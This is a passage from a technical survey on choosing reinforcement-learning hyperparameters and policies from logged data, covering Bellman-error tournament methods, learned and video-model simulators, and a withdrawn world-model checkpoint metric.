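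Liu, Zhao and colleagues found in early tests that FQE often diverged on policies trained by conservative Q-learning. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained 90 policies with the same algorithm on Atari games. They estimated the policies' returns with FQE on five datasets, and the estimates ranked the policies poorly.

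Researchers have therefore looked for ways to compare trained value functions (the previous section's critics) on held-out transitions. The comparison method should have no settings of its own, or only settings that can be tuned by ordinary validation.

### Bellman error and its biased stand-in

A policy's true value function satisfies the Bellman equation: the value of a state and action equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The Bellman error of a candidate is its average squared violation of this equation on the log:

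$$\text{BE}(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[\Bigl(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))\mid s,a\right]\Bigr)^2\right].$$

The true value function has a Bellman error of zero. The inner expectation averages over every next state that could have followed, but the log shows only one of them. Squared temporal-difference (TD) error uses that one next state instead, and so it also counts the randomness of the environment:

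$$\text{TD}(Q)=\text{BE}(Q)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[\text{Var}\left(r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))\mid s,a\right)\right].$$

The variance term depends on $Q$, so it can change which candidate scores best. Suppose state A gives no reward and leads to B or C with equal probability. B ends the episode with a reward of 0, and C ends it with a reward of 2. There is no discounting. In the log, 90% of the transitions start from A, because many records stop after one step. The table compares the correct value function with a wrong one that gives every state the value 1.

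| Start of transition | Share of log | Correct value | Its squared TD error | Wrong value | Its squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.9 | | 0.1 |

Squared TD error ranks the wrong function ahead of the correct one, with a score of 0.1 against 0.9. The correct function's score is all variance, because its Bellman error is 0, and the wrong function's score is all Bellman error. A larger log with the same proportions would give the same ranking.

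An unbiased estimate needs two independent next states from the same state and action, so that we can multiply their TD errors instead of squaring one. From A, the correct function's errors are +1 or −1 with independent signs, so their product averages 0. A simulator can supply the second sample, but a hospital cannot observe the same patient over the same hour twice. This is called the double-sampling problem. It disappears when transitions are deterministic, because the variance is then zero.

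### Grouping transitions to average out the noise

Batch value-function tournament (BVFT), a theoretical algorithm by Xie and Jiang that Zhang and Jiang turned into a practical one, removes the noise by averaging over groups of transitions. To score candidate $Q_i$ against another candidate $Q_j$, it takes three steps:

1. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if $Q_i$ gives them equal values and $Q_j$ does too.
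2. Average the targets $r+\gamma Q_i(s',\pi(s'))$ over the logged transitions in each group.
3. Compute the root mean square gap between $Q_i$ and these group averages.

The algorithm repeats this for every $Q_j$, takes the largest gap as the score of $Q_i$, and selects the candidate with the smallest score.

In the example, grouping by both candidates' values puts A, B and C in separate groups. The correct function's targets at A are 0 and 2, which average to its value of 1, so its score is 0. The wrong function is off by 1 at B and C and scores $\sqrt{0.1}=0.32$. Comparing the candidates in pairs is essential because grouping by the wrong function's values alone would put the whole log in one group, where the targets average 1, and the wrong function would also score 0.

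Learned value functions almost never give two state-action pairs the same value, so BVFT must round the values before grouping them. With very fine rounding, every transition gets its own group and the score becomes the squared TD error again. Very coarse rounding groups pairs that differ in value. Both extremes tend to raise the score, so Zhang and Jiang compute it at several resolutions and keep the lowest, which leaves the method with no settings to tune.

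One proven guarantee covers choosing among value functions of a single fixed policy. It assumes the data have broad coverage, summarised by a constant $C$, and its error bound has two parts. The first shrinks so slowly with more data that halving it takes 16 times as many transitions. The second does not shrink with more data, and equals $(2+4\sqrt C)/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error of the best candidate. With $C=4$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that factor is 1,000, so the guarantee is informative only if some candidate is almost exactly right.

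Zhang and Jiang tested BVFT on five Atari games and four small control problems, with 50,000 transitions for selection. BVFT almost always beat squared TD error by a wide margin, even on cart-pole and a pendulum, where the dynamics are deterministic and squared TD error is therefore unbiased. Double-sampling bias can't be the only weakness of TD error, then. Picking the highest average value did as well as BVFT on some tasks and failed badly on others. FQE needed about 20 times as much data to match BVFT on Atari.

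BVFT did much worse on simulated robots with continuous actions, where no method that relied on the critics from training consistently beat a random ranking. The policies had often converged long before their critics, so none of the candidate critics was accurate. Zhang and Jiang then trained several versions of FQE for each policy and used a variant of BVFT to choose among them. The chosen estimates were more accurate than those from the best single FQE configuration on all three robots. This gives a direct way to tune FQE, but the FQE runs used a million transitions, so the method lost most of its advantage of needing little data. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of candidates.

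### Scoring FQE's updates one at a time

*Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (Miyaguchi, 2022) uses the fact that each round of FQE is an ordinary regression with fixed targets, so held-out error can compare configurations fairly within a round.

In each round, the method uses each configuration's current value function to compute targets on held-out transitions. It then measures the configuration's squared error in predicting those targets, and the error every other configuration would have on the same targets. The configuration's regret for the round is its own error minus the lowest of these errors. If its error is 109 and the lowest is 104, the regret is 5. Randomness in the environment may account for 100 of each error, but it adds equally to both and cancels in the subtraction. The final score is a discounted sum of the square roots of the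 regrets over the rounds. The method has no settings of its own.

The guarantee assumes that every state and action the policy reaches has some chance of appearing in the log. It bounds the error in the estimated return by two terms. The first depends on how closely the best configuration can reproduce a true Bellman update, and it does not shrink as the log grows. The second shrinks with the fourth root of the number of transitions, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Both terms grow as the policy's behaviour differs more from the behaviour in the log.

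Miyaguchi tested the method on a simulated inventory problem with 480 logged transitions from a random policy. The eight configurations differed in the number of decision trees in the regression model. Regret minimisation beat most versions of a rival method that needs a hand-chosen kernel (a measure of similarity between transitions). The advantage was clearest with long horizons and with policies unlike the random one. The test covered only one small problem, and the method applies only to estimators that work like FQE.

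### Weighting the errors instead of squaring them

The noise in the next state causes bias only because the TD error is squared. LSTD-Tournament, by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, multiplies the TD error by a number that depends only on the starting state and action, and then averages:

$$\text{score}(Q_i)=\max_k\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[Q_k(s,a)\left(Q_i(s,a)-r-\gamma Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\right)\right]\right|.$$

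The weights $Q_k$ are the candidates themselves. The true value function's TD errors average zero at every state and action, so its score is zero whatever the weights. In the example, the correct function scores 0 and the wrong one 0.1. The algorithm is named after least-squares temporal-difference learning, a classical method for linear value functions, because it gives that method each pair of candidates as two input features.

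The guarantee assumes that the true value function is among the candidates and that, for each pair that includes it, a two-by-two matrix computed from the log is far from singular. Under these assumptions, halving the error takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times as much for BVFT. The guarantee becomes very weak when two candidates are nearly identical, because the matrix is then nearly singular. Tuning often produces such pairs, for example when two configurations differ only in training length.

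Liu, Zhao and colleagues also consider candidates that are dynamics models. Scoring these models by the distance between the simulated next state and the recorded one has a version of the double-sampling problem. Suppose the real next state is 0 or 2 with equal chance. A perfect model draws 0 or 2 independently, so it is off by 2 half the time and its average squared distance is 2. A model that always predicts 1 scores better, with an average squared distance of 1. They instead estimate the Bellman error of each model's value function, using the other candidate models to estimate the averages over next states that the log lacks. This method assumes that one of the models is correct.

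Liu, Zhao and colleagues also changed how such selectors are tested. Earlier studies produced the candidates with FQE, whose unstable training made the candidates' quality hard to control. They instead alter the real simulator, a Hopper robot, and run the policy in each altered version to compute its value function. They then know how wrong each candidate is, and can test selectors for value functions and for dynamics models on the same cases. LSTD-Tournament beat BVFT and the other baselines in this test. However, the errors of a slightly altered simulator are smoother than those of a network that extrapolates beyond its logged data, so the test may overstate how well all the selectors work.

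### Differences between candidates as weights

The October 2026 paper *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* keeps the weighted average but changes the weight to the difference between two candidates, $h_{ij}=Q_i-Q_j$. If $Q_j$ happens to be the true value function, $h_{ij}$ is exactly the error of $Q_i$, and this weight exposes that error directly. The method, pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), scores each candidate by

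$$\max_j\left\{\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[h_{ij}\left(Q_i-r-\gamma Q_i'\right)\right]\right|-\tfrac14\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[h_{ij}\left(h_{ij}-\gamma h_{ij}'\right)\right]\right|\right\},$$

where a prime marks the value at the next state under the policy's action. The correct function in the example scores 0 and the wrong one 0.075.

The subtracted penalty matters when no candidate is exactly right. Even the best candidate then has some TD error that does not average out, and comparing it with a very inaccurate $Q_j$ multiplies that error by a large weight. The first term grows linearly with the weight, while the penalty grows quadratically, so very inaccurate comparators lose their influence. The paper proves that without the penalty, the method can pick a candidate whose error is arbitrarily many times larger than the best candidate's.

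Unlike LSTD-Tournament's guarantee, PBV's does not weaken when candidates are nearly identical. PBV does need a condition linking the log to the policy's dynamics, which holds automatically when the policy produced the log. Otherwise, it is sufficient that taking one step with the policy from the logged states makes no state-action pair more than $1/\gamma^2$ times as common as it is in the log. At $\gamma=0.99$ that limit is 1.02, which few new policies would meet. The paper calls this condition stronger than necessary, but developers have no simple way to check the weaker one.

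A second version drops the condition by reweighting the log towards the states and actions that the policy would visit. It selects the estimator for those weights by a similar tournament. In the experiments, the researchers also discarded estimators with very uneven weights, capped the weights at 50, and flattened them by a chosen amount. These steps add settings that must themselves be chosen, so part of the original tuning problem remains.

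The table gives the average absolute error of the selected return estimate, using 3,200 validation transitions. The Hopper columns use the candidates from Liu, Zhao and colleagues. The last column uses 60 FQE configurations on D4RL logs for four simulated robots, and its errors are divided by the range of the policies' true returns.

| Selector | Hopper, value functions | Hopper, poor coverage | Hopper, dynamics models | Four robots, FQE candidates |
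|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 1.25 | 0.599 |
| PBV, reweighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 1.61 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, original | 2.46 | 6.50 | 1.89 | 0.587 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 1.36 | 0.597 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 2.56 | 0.733 |

All four tournament methods beat squared TD error everywhere, and PBV was the best or nearly the best on Hopper. On the four robots, the tournament methods were almost equal, with errors of about 60% of the gap between the best and worst policies. If that range were known, always guessing its midpoint would give an error of at most 50% of the gap. A selector can't do better than its best candidate, so some of this error may come from the FQE runs.

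Reweighting helped in a separate test where the policy under evaluation had produced about a tenth of the logged episodes. The reweighted version had a lower average error than the unweighted version and both forms of LSTD-Tournament at every sample size. With a hospital's log, however, there is no assurance that any clinician acted like the new policy.

### Low Bellman error with a high value error

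Even an exact measurement of Bellman error would not rank value functions by their accuracy. As the previous section showed, the error in the estimated return is the discounted sum of the Bellman violations along the policy's path, so violations of opposite sign cancel. With $\gamma=0.99$, a candidate whose violations alternate between +1 and −1 has a Bellman error of 1, but its return estimate is off by only 0.5. A candidate whose violation is +0.1 at every step has a Bellman error of 0.01, but its return estimate is off by 10.

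Biswas, Li and Zhu showed how much this can matter in practice in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (September 2026). Their estimator combines one-step and two-step Bellman violations, with a setting $\alpha$ that ranges from 0 (one step only) to 1 (two steps only). They tried to choose among five values of $\alpha$ with two rules that use only held-out data. Both rules average weighted TD errors, as the tournament methods do. The scaled rule tests each candidate on its own mixture of one-step and two-step errors. The studentised rule tests every candidate on the same errors and divides by their estimated noise.

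The table covers 100 runs in each of six simulated environments. The error columns show average squared error as a multiple of the error of the best $\alpha$ in each run. Choosing $\alpha$ at random would find the best one in 20% of runs.

| Environment | Scaled rule finds the best $\alpha$ | Studentised rule finds the best $\alpha$ | Error with studentised rule | Error with $\alpha=0$ always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
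| Linear system | 59% | 3% | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Partly hidden state | 53% | 9% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Robot opens door | 39% | 39% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Robot opens drawer | 65% | 38% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Robot presses button | 55% | 12% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Robot opens faucet | 41% | 12% | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The studentised rule did worse than a random pick in four of the six environments, and always using $\alpha=0$ would have given a lower average error in all six. Biswas and colleagues conclude that ranking by an observable Bellman criterion need not match ranking by true value error. A developer could not have told from the log which of the two rules to trust. They also chose the estimator's other settings by true error in pilot runs, so even this test did not rely on logged data alone.

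### Selection is as hard as evaluation

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, selecting a policy needs no less data than estimating every candidate's return, even though selection only requires knowing which candidate is best. They call a selection method sound if, with high probability, it picks a policy whose return is within $\epsilon$ of the best candidate's.

A developer who can estimate every candidate's return to within $\epsilon/2$ can pick the one with the highest estimate, and its return will be within $\epsilon$ of the best candidate's. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

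For the other direction, the proof uses a selector to evaluate a policy. Suppose the policy's return is between 0 and 100. The proof adds a first decision to the environment. One option gives a fixed return of 50 and ends the episode, and the other starts the policy. The selector then chooses between them. If it picks the policy, the policy's return is about 50 or more, and the next comparison uses a fixed return of 75. Otherwise, the next comparison uses 25. Seven comparisons narrow the range to less than 1, apart from the selector's own tolerance. Selection must therefore need roughly as much data as evaluation does.

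Known lower bounds for evaluation therefore apply to selection. With $A$ actions and $H$ decisions per episode, and no further assumptions, any sound method needs on the order of

$$\frac{A^{H-1}}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, whichever policy collected them. For an insulin controller that can raise, lower or keep the rate over 20 decisions, $3^{19}$ is about 1.2 billion, before dividing by $\epsilon^2$. This is a worst case, and some selection problems are trivial. If all the candidates earn the same return, any choice is right, even though estimating that return may be hard. But a developer who expects to need less data has to rely on some assumption about the environment, the log or the candidates. FQE needs a log that covers every candidate policy and a network that can represent the value functions.

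### When Bellman error makes selection cheaper

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also work out when Bellman error can replace evaluation. They consider candidates in which the policy always takes the action its value function rates highest, and they measure violations of the Bellman equation for the best possible policy. Selecting the smallest Bellman error then needs two conditions that FQE does not:

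- The log must cover an optimal policy as well as the candidates, so that no policy visits a state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the log does.
- At least one candidate must have a Bellman error close to zero.

If the smallest Bellman error among the candidates is $\epsilon_{\text{sub}}$ and the estimation error is $\epsilon_{\text{est}}$, the selected policy's return is within $2H\sqrt{C(\epsilon_{\text{sub}}+\epsilon_{\text{est}})}$ of the best candidate's. With $H=20$ decisions, $C=4$ and a combined error of 0.01, this bound is 8, while the maximum return is 20 if rewards are at most 1 per step. More data reduces $\epsilon_{\text{est}}$ but not $\epsilon_{\text{sub}}$, and a developer usually cannot verify either condition from the log.

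When the conditions hold, Bellman error has the advantage of being easier to estimate than a return. In a deterministic environment, squared TD error measures it directly. In a random one, their method, Identifiable Bellman Error Selection (IBES), trains a second model to predict each candidate's TD error from the state and action. The noise averages out in that prediction. At A in the earlier example, the correct function's TD errors are +1 and −1, so the best prediction is 0. The second model's targets are fixed and recorded, so ordinary held-out validation can choose its size. IBES can therefore be tuned without another estimator that itself needs tuning, provided the two conditions hold.

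On cart-pole and Acrobot, with and without added randomness, IBES needed less data than other methods based on Bellman error, and it often beat FQE when data were scarce. However, IBES sometimes chose a value function that had a small Bellman error but was far from optimal, and FQE sometimes greatly overestimated the value of one policy. Using FQE to shortlist ten policies and IBES to choose one of them worked consistently well and did better than either method alone.

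The result did not hold in a harder test. The team split a million logged transitions from the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest in half, using one half to train policies and the other to select among them. Neither IBES nor FQE consistently beat a random choice. On Breakout, when the candidates came from early in training, IBES tended to pick the least-trained ones. Their value functions were still small everywhere, so their Bellman errors were small too. IBES did better with candidates from late in training, which were more likely to include one close to optimal. FQE depended less on which candidates were available, but its results varied widely across random seeds.

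## Testing configurations in a simulator learned from the logs

A developer can turn the log into a simulator, run every candidate configuration in it and choose the one with the highest simulated return, instead of estimating each policy's value with a critic. This works for any setting, including run-time settings. It can also test an agent that keeps learning after deployment, whereas FQE can evaluate only a fixed policy. SOReL, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm by Fellows and colleagues, runs policies in models drawn from a posterior distribution.

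The simulator has to rank the candidates correctly, but its returns need not be accurate. A bias shared equally by every candidate doesn't affect the order, but overrating weak candidates more than strong ones is risky because it narrows the gaps between them. Suppose two robot policies succeed in 20% and 80% of real attempts, but in 70% and 85% of simulated ones. The simulated order is right, but a further error of 20 points in either simulated rate could reverse it. Separating the two policies by two standard errors takes about 4 runs of each at the real rates and about 60 at the simulated rates.

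### Tuning an agent that keeps learning

*No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that learn while deployed. In its example, an agent will learn to run the pumps at a water treatment plant that has logs from human operators. Someone must choose the agent's learning rate and other settings before it starts. The goal is the highest total reward over the learning period, so early mistakes count against a configuration.

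Wang and colleagues call the learned simulator a calibration model. For each configuration, a new agent learns inside it for a fixed number of steps. The developer repeats this several times, averages the returns and deploys the configuration with the highest average. They expected choosing a configuration this way to be easier than learning a policy from the log, because the agent can correct itself after deployment and there are few configurations to choose from.

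The difficulty is that the simulator must run for the whole learning period, which can be thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues extended the simulation lemma to this case. Let $T$ be the number of steps, $r_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $\varepsilon_p$ the largest sum of absolute differences between the true and simulated next-state probabilities. If the rewards are known and enough runs average out the noise, the chosen configuration loses at most

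$$\varepsilon_p\,r_{\max}\,T^2$$

compared with the best one. The total reward cannot exceed $r_{\max}T$. For $T=15{,}000$, keeping the guaranteed loss below 10% of that maximum requires $\varepsilon_p$ below 0.000007, which no learned simulator is likely to reach. Wang and colleagues call the result a sanity check. They expect return to change smoothly with most settings, so that in practice the error only has to be smaller than the gap between a group of good configurations and the rest.

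### A simulator made of logged transitions

A neural network that takes its own predictions as input can drift into impossible states. Wang and colleagues avoided this with a simulator that only returns states from the log. Given a state and an action, it finds the three most similar logged states in which the same action was taken. It picks one at random, favouring closer ones, and returns the reward and next state recorded there. If the distances are $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the probability of picking state $i$ is proportional to $1-d_i/(d_1+d_2+d_3)$. Distances of 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 42%, 33% and 25%.

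On the insulin ward, if the agent raised the infusion rate for a patient with a glucose of 180, the simulator would look up similar moments when clinicians raised the rate and continue from what happened next in one of them. Every simulated state comes from a real patient's record, however long the simulation runs. The sequence can still be unrealistic, because it joins pieces of different patients' records.

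The result depends on what counts as similar. Two points on either side of a thin wall have nearly the same coordinates, but an agent may need many steps to get from one to the other. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a network $\psi$ to place states close together when one soon follows the other, by minimising

$$\sum_{t}\|\psi(s_t)-\psi(s_{t+1})\|^2+\sum_{i,j}\left[\left(\psi(s_i)^\top\psi(s_j)\right)^2-\|\psi(s_i)\|^2-\|\psi(s_j)\|^2\right].$$

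The first sum pulls the vectors of successive states together. In the second sum, the squared product pushes the vectors of randomly paired states towards right angles, and the subtracted terms keep the vectors from shrinking to zero. The result is called a Laplace representation, and distance is measured between these vectors.

When the log contains no similar state with the chosen action, the simulator ends the episode with the lowest return in the log. This is pessimistic, like MOPO's penalty, but it is meant only to keep the agent in the part of the simulator that reflects real data. The agent may still explore such actions after deployment. With an optimistic default, the agent might spend most of its time on an unknown action, and the developer would tune the agent's settings for an invented situation.

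### Acrobot, Puddle World and Cartpole

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Acrobot and on Puddle World, where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding puddles. The agent learned action values from its own experience using the Expected Sarsa algorithm. Its settings included the learning rate, the momentum, the randomness of its actions and the initial values. The log held 5,000 transitions from a near-optimal policy. They measured each configuration's true performance by running it in the real environment for 15,000 steps on Acrobot and 30,000 on Puddle World, and averaging over 30 runs. They repeated the process 30 times, each time collecting a log, building a simulator and choosing a configuration.

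On both tasks, the nearest-neighbour simulator led to the same choices as a search in the real environment. A neural-network simulator sometimes led to good choices but often to poor ones. Fitted Q-iteration, which learns a policy from the log and then keeps it fixed, generally did worse than an agent with randomly chosen settings, even after considerable tuning. That comparison favours the learning agents, because after deployment they collected three to six times as much new data as the log contained.

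The chosen configurations still performed well with only 500 logged transitions, and when a naive policy that reached the goal about 12 times in 5,000 steps of Acrobot collected the log. They also performed well when the team doubled the length and mass of Acrobot's first link after collecting the log. Fixed policies from the original Acrobot did worse on the altered one.

The method failed on Cartpole. A near-optimal policy almost never drops the pole, so a simulator built from its log never simulated a fall, and most configurations looked excellent. A log from a policy that failed twice as often had the same problem. A random policy's log contained many falls and led to better choices, but it had no examples of the pole staying balanced for long, and the chosen settings still performed poorly. A log from skilled operators can therefore produce a bad simulator, because they avoided the failures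 that distinguish good settings from bad ones.

### A test at a water treatment plant

In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a real plant in Alberta. They used a week of data with 142 variables to tune the learning rate of an agent that predicts future sensor readings. The agent takes no actions, so they could find the true ranking of learning rates by replaying held-out records. This test is also easier than tuning a control agent, because the prediction agent cannot push the plant into unrecorded states.

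Two kinds of neural-network simulator tended to collapse after about 50 to 100 steps and ranked the learning rates poorly. The nearest-neighbour simulators produced membrane-pressure curves that resembled the real ones over 30,000 steps, and generally ranked the learning rates correctly. Their curves were less accurate for water temperature and turbidity. On those two sensors, plain distance ranked the learning rates better than the Laplace representation, which the team had tuned for pressure. The similarity measure therefore also needs tuning.

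### Ranking robot policies inside video models

For robots that act on camera images, the simulator is usually a video model. Given the current images and the robot's next actions, it generates the images that would follow. The policy chooses its next actions based on the generated images, and a person or a vision-language model judges whether the task succeeded.

*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compare simulated success rates with those from trials on real robots. *RoboScape* (2025), *DreamTrue* (2026), *PrimeSim* (2026) and *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) use a conventional physics simulator in place of real robots. Most report the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the pairs of success rates lie to a straight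 line and is therefore unaffected by any bias that is the same for every policy.

| Study | Policies | Reference | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 4 | Real robot | Pearson 0.94, average of three tasks |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 8 | Real robot | Accurate ranking, rates too low |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | Real robot | Pearson 0.98 |
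| *RoboScape* | Checkpoints of one policy | Physics simulator | Pearson 0.95 |
| *DreamTrue* | 4, in 24 combinations with tasks and difficulty | Physics simulator | Spearman 0.94 |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 | Physics simulator | Spearman 1.00, Pearson 0.99 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | Physics simulator | Pearson −0.31 to 0.60 for seven video models |

*PrimeSim* ranked eight policies in exactly the right order, which would happen by chance once in 40,320 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But its developers chose policies that clearly differed in ability, with success rates from 29% to 85%. Zhang and colleagues set a harder test. They computed the correlation separately for each of 20 two-armed tasks and then averaged, and three of their five policies were versions of the same model trained on different amounts of data. Random variation does not explain the low correlations, because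 rerunning the physics simulator gave results that correlated at 0.94 with those of its first run. This test is closer to the situation of someone choosing among similar configurations for one task.

Two of the high correlations also come from an easier set-up. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* and *DreamTrue*, the video model received the policies' action sequences in advance, so no policy had to react to generated images.

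Simulated success rates can be too low or too high. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) tested a policy that had produced part of the video model's training data, then added noise to the policy's actions. The video model underrated the original policy on all four task groups, for example at 69% instead of 91%. It overrated the noisy versions, giving 50% instead of 9% at the lowest noise level, but still ranked the three noise levels correctly. A comparison model in *PrimeSim* underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two video models overrated success, especially for weak checkpoints. Both errors shrink the differences between policies that a developer needs to see.

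One plausible reason these models overrate weak policies is that developers train them mainly on successful demonstrations. The models have seen few failed grasps, so they tend to generate a successful ending. *MiraBench* (2026) tested video models on actions altered so that the task should fail. DreamDojo-2B still showed success in 60% of the clips, while Wan2.1-14B never did.

The video models also predict the effects of small scene changes poorly. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of nearby conditions between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 points. The seven models understated the change in 95% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. A configuration chosen using these models may be much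 less robust than their predictions suggest.

The simulator's settings can also change the ranking. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), cutting the number of steps used to generate each video from ten to two reversed the order of two policies in some models. Choosing a video model by how its videos look is risky too. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared automatic video metrics with human ratings of how well simulated episodes matched real ones. Background consistency correlated at −0.45 with the ratings, because a video in which nothing moves scores well on it. Consistency of the main objects correlated at 0.88, though the ratings also gave credit for visual quality.

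### When the simulator shares the policy's blind spots

One objection to training both the policies and the simulator on the same log is that the test is circular. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that the simulator can be unreliable wherever a policy departs from the behaviour policy. If the log lacks an outcome, the policy cannot learn to avoid it and tests in the simulator cannot reveal it, as happened with falls in Cartpole.

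The problem is worse if the solver trained the policies in the same simulator, because they will have learned to exploit its errors, as *RENEW* (2026) notes. Suppose the candidates differ in MOPO's penalty weight $\eta$. With $\eta=0$, the solver maximises the simulated return. If the developer also ranks candidates by simulated return, $\eta=0$ should win regardless of its real return. For example, a penalised policy with a simulated return of 70 and a real return of 65 would lose to an unpenalised one with 90 and 40.

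Choosing a few settings leaves less room to exploit the simulator's errors than training a whole policy does. When Wang and colleagues replaced their grid of configurations with more thorough searches over two settings, the chosen configurations did better in the real environment. But the best policy learned inside the simulator, deployed unchanged on the altered Acrobot, did worse than the policy from fitted Q-iteration.

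Training the policy and building the simulator on separate data helps with chance errors. If a few patients happened to recover after a risky dose, a policy trained on their records may favour that dose, but a simulator built from other patients' records will not repeat the coincidence. However, neither half of the log contains outcomes for doses that no clinician gave. Coblin and colleagues trained their agent on six months of plant data and built the simulator from the next six. When they replayed later plant records to the agent, very small learning rates worked well soon after the training period but worse three months later. In the simulator, moderate rates, between 0.00001 and 0.0001, did best, and the differences between periods did not appear. Starting simulations from states typical of the test period helped little.

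**Data from outside the log** can fill gaps in it. In *DreamTrue*, further training on what would have happened under other actions cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), adding new policy failures reduced optimism by 12.4 points but also lowered the predicted value of successful actions. The paper did not test whether the repaired model ranked policies better. Such data usually require new trials or a physics simulator, which a hospital may not have.

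General video is easier to obtain, but the evidence that it helps is weaker. When Ma and colleagues added videos of everyday physics to robot data, their average video score rose from 0.565 to 0.614. The gain came from photometric consistency, a metric they found misleading. The average of the other six metrics fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612.

**Pessimism** assigns a bad outcome to actions that the log lacks, so a configuration cannot score well by choosing them. It also rejects any of those actions that would have worked. The assigned outcome has to be bad enough. Wang and colleagues took theirs from the log, but in a log with few failures even the lowest return may be good.

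Using an ensemble of simulators reduces the risk that a result depends on one unusual stretch of the log. Coblin and colleagues divided their data into five consecutive blocks, built five simulators that each left out a different block, and scored every configuration by its worst rank. A configuration that ranks first in four simulators and sixth in the fifth therefore loses to one that ranks second or third in all five. This method doesn't protect against events missing from all five blocks.

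## Whether a proxy holds on new training runs, and what a few real trials add

Researchers usually test a proxy on the same training runs in which they found it. A developer applies it to a new run, perhaps with another random seed or machine, where it may not track deployed performance. In 2026 one proxy for a lunar-lander world model looked convincing on a single run but failed on later ones.

### A measure that tracked one training run

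Smolyanskiy (2026), in *Predicting Closed-Loop Performance of Latent World Models*, trained a world model for 500 epochs (passes through the data) on 872 simulated landings flown by two human pilots, saving it every five epochs. A CEM planner flew 20 episodes with each of the 100 checkpoints. The planner's return, averaged over seven neighbouring checkpoints, rose to +153 at epoch 310, then fell to −55 at epoch 405. Validation loss kept improving, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss, as is usual, gave one from after the drop.

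| How to choose the checkpoint | Epoch chosen | Planner's return |
|---|---|---|
| Highest smoothed return, which requires trials | 310 | +153.0 |
| Lowest validation loss | 470 | +79.3 |
| Lowest error in predicted total reward | 460 | +2.9 |
| Lowest reward observability fraction | 250 | +115.8 |
| Lowest combined score | 280 | +162.8 |

Smolyanskiy compared 40 offline metrics with the smoothed return, and the strongest predictor was the reward observability fraction (ROF). The world model summarises the situation in a latent state of 272 numbers. One part of the network predicts the lander's observations from this state, and another part predicts the reward. A small change to the latent state alters the predicted observations over the next 25 steps if it lies in certain directions, which control theory calls observable. ROF is the share of the reward prediction's sensitivity that lies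 in those directions:

$$\text{ROF}=\frac{\|V^\top r\|^2}{\|r\|^2}.$$

Here $r$ is the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to the latent state, and the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the observable directions. Suppose the latent state has two numbers, the observations depend only on the first, and the reward depends equally on both. Then $r=(1,1)$ and ROF is 0.5. The combined score in the table adds three terms to ROF, including the observation error over a rollout.

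There was a plausible reason to prefer a low ROF. During training, real observations correct the latent state at every step, but a planner simulates 25 steps without corrections. If the observable directions drift during those steps, reward predictions that rely on them will drift too.

The rank correlation between ROF and the smoothed return was −0.71, compared with 0.09 for validation loss. The paper's p-value of about $10^{-15}$ treats the 100 checkpoints as independent, but each continues from the weights of the one before, and smoothing averages each return with those of its neighbours. The return rose once and fell once during this run, so a metric only had to change direction at about the right time to correlate strongly with it, and it is not surprising that one of the 40 metrics did.

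### Repeating the training run

Smolyanskiy and Shock withdrew the claim in the third version of the paper, released in October 2026. They trained eight models with identical code, and in five of the runs the planner's return collapsed while validation loss kept improving. The correlation between ROF and return ranged from −0.71 to +0.79 across runs. In the +0.79 run, a developer who followed the original advice would have picked one of the worst checkpoints.

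Training in the original run stopped at epoch 300 and resumed in a new process, which reset the optimiser's running averages and the random number stream. Smolyanskiy and Shock therefore also trained uninterrupted runs and runs with a deliberate reset, on several kinds of graphics card. An independent implementation reproduced the changes in ROF to three decimal places, so a coding error in the measure is unlikely to explain the failure. The return, however, depended on the whole course of training.

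They also found three problems with the measure itself:

- **Noise.** ROF is an average over sampled latent states. Recomputing it with 64 states instead of 128 gave values that correlated at only 0.50 with the originals. The average change was 0.009, and the standard deviation of ROF within a run was only 0.011, so the checkpoint with the lowest value could easily owe its position to sampling noise.
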